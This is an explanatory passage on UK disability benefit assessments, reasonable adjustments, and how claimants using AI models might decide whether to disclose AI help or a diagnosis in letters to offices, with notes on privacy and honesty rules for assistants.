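In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld a tribunal's finding that the assessment for a different benefit put people with mental health problems at a substantial disadvantage. The assessment relied heavily on claimants to describe their own condition. The court did not settle what the department would have to change to meet the duty. This is often difficult to determine, because what counts as reasonable depends on matters such as cost, practicality and whether the change would work.

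An assistant can help by turning a general difficulty into a request that an office can grant or refuse. A caseworker can act on "Please reply in writing, because I can't follow detailed questions by phone", but not on "I struggle with bureaucracy". Other users might ask for questions in advance, a larger font or more time. The assistant can also mention that users have a right to ask for such changes, as many people don't know about it.

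Offices should still have to write clearly and offer alternatives to the telephone, though they might one day argue that free chatbots have removed the disadvantage. Assistants make mistakes that the claimant has to answer for, and some people can't use them or don't want to. The duty covers disabled people in general, so it shouldn't end just because some of them have found a workaround.

### Telling the office about AI and about a diagnosis

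A user can decide separately whether to mention the assistant and whether to mention a diagnosis. The table shows what each combination might look like in the invented case, assuming the words are true of the user.

| What the user discloses | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Neither | "Please reply in writing." |
| AI help only | "I used an AI assistant to put this letter in order. I have checked the facts." |
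| A diagnosis only | "I am autistic and find phone calls hard to follow. Please reply in writing." |
| Both | "I am dyslexic and used an AI assistant to write this letter. I have checked the facts." |

British law does not generally require private individuals to tell an office that they used AI to draft a letter. Some courts and forms may have their own rules, and anyone asked directly should answer truthfully. Disclosure can explain why someone who hesitates on the phone sent a fluent letter, and can stop the official from treating the prose as evidence of the person's ability.

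Disclosing the use of an assistant might support a PIP claim. Needing an aid to read or understand written information scores two points. The regulations define an aid as a device that improves, provides or replaces an impaired physical or mental function. Whether an assistant that explains letters counts as an aid seems to be untested, but a user who needs one for that purpose has a reason to mention it.

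Mentioning AI may lead the reader to take the letter less seriously, especially in an office where staff are already tired of long AI-written complaints. Adding "I have checked the facts" may reduce this risk, but the user should write it only if they have. Mentioning AI has little benefit in a short, accurate letter about a simple matter.

Disclosing a diagnosis is more personal, and harder to take back. The user has little choice on a disability benefit form, which asks about their conditions, but more in a complaint to an energy company or a letter about council tax. Disclosure can help the user get an adjustment, and in one experiment it made strangers warmer towards each other, though not better at passing on information. It can also prompt stereotypes, and the information may stay on file for years, where later staff will read it without the rest of the letter. UK data protection law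 gives health information extra protection, but a caseworker with a good reason can still see it.

Users can often get what they need by describing the difficulty without naming the condition. For example, "I find phone calls hard to follow" tells the office enough to change how it contacts them. The office may ask for more information if the adjustment is expensive or unusual, and the user can decide then whether to give it.

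Neither decision belongs to the assistant, even if it remembers a diagnosis from a conversation months earlier. Under the 2025 Spec, models were to treat private material as confidential when its status was unclear. Before sharing it with an outside party, they were to consider whether the recipient was trustworthy and whether the user's request covered the disclosure. Under the current edition, as Mowshowitz summarises it, models should also use what they know about a user without revealing private information. So the assistant can use a remembered diagnosis to format its explanation of a letter, but it should ask the user before putting the word "autistic" in the reply.

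An agent that deals with the office directly has less freedom to keep quiet about the use of AI. If a caseworker in a web chat asks whether they are talking to the claimant, the agent's reply is its own statement, not a draft for the user to sign. Anthropic's honesty rules therefore apply in full, and Claude could not answer yes.
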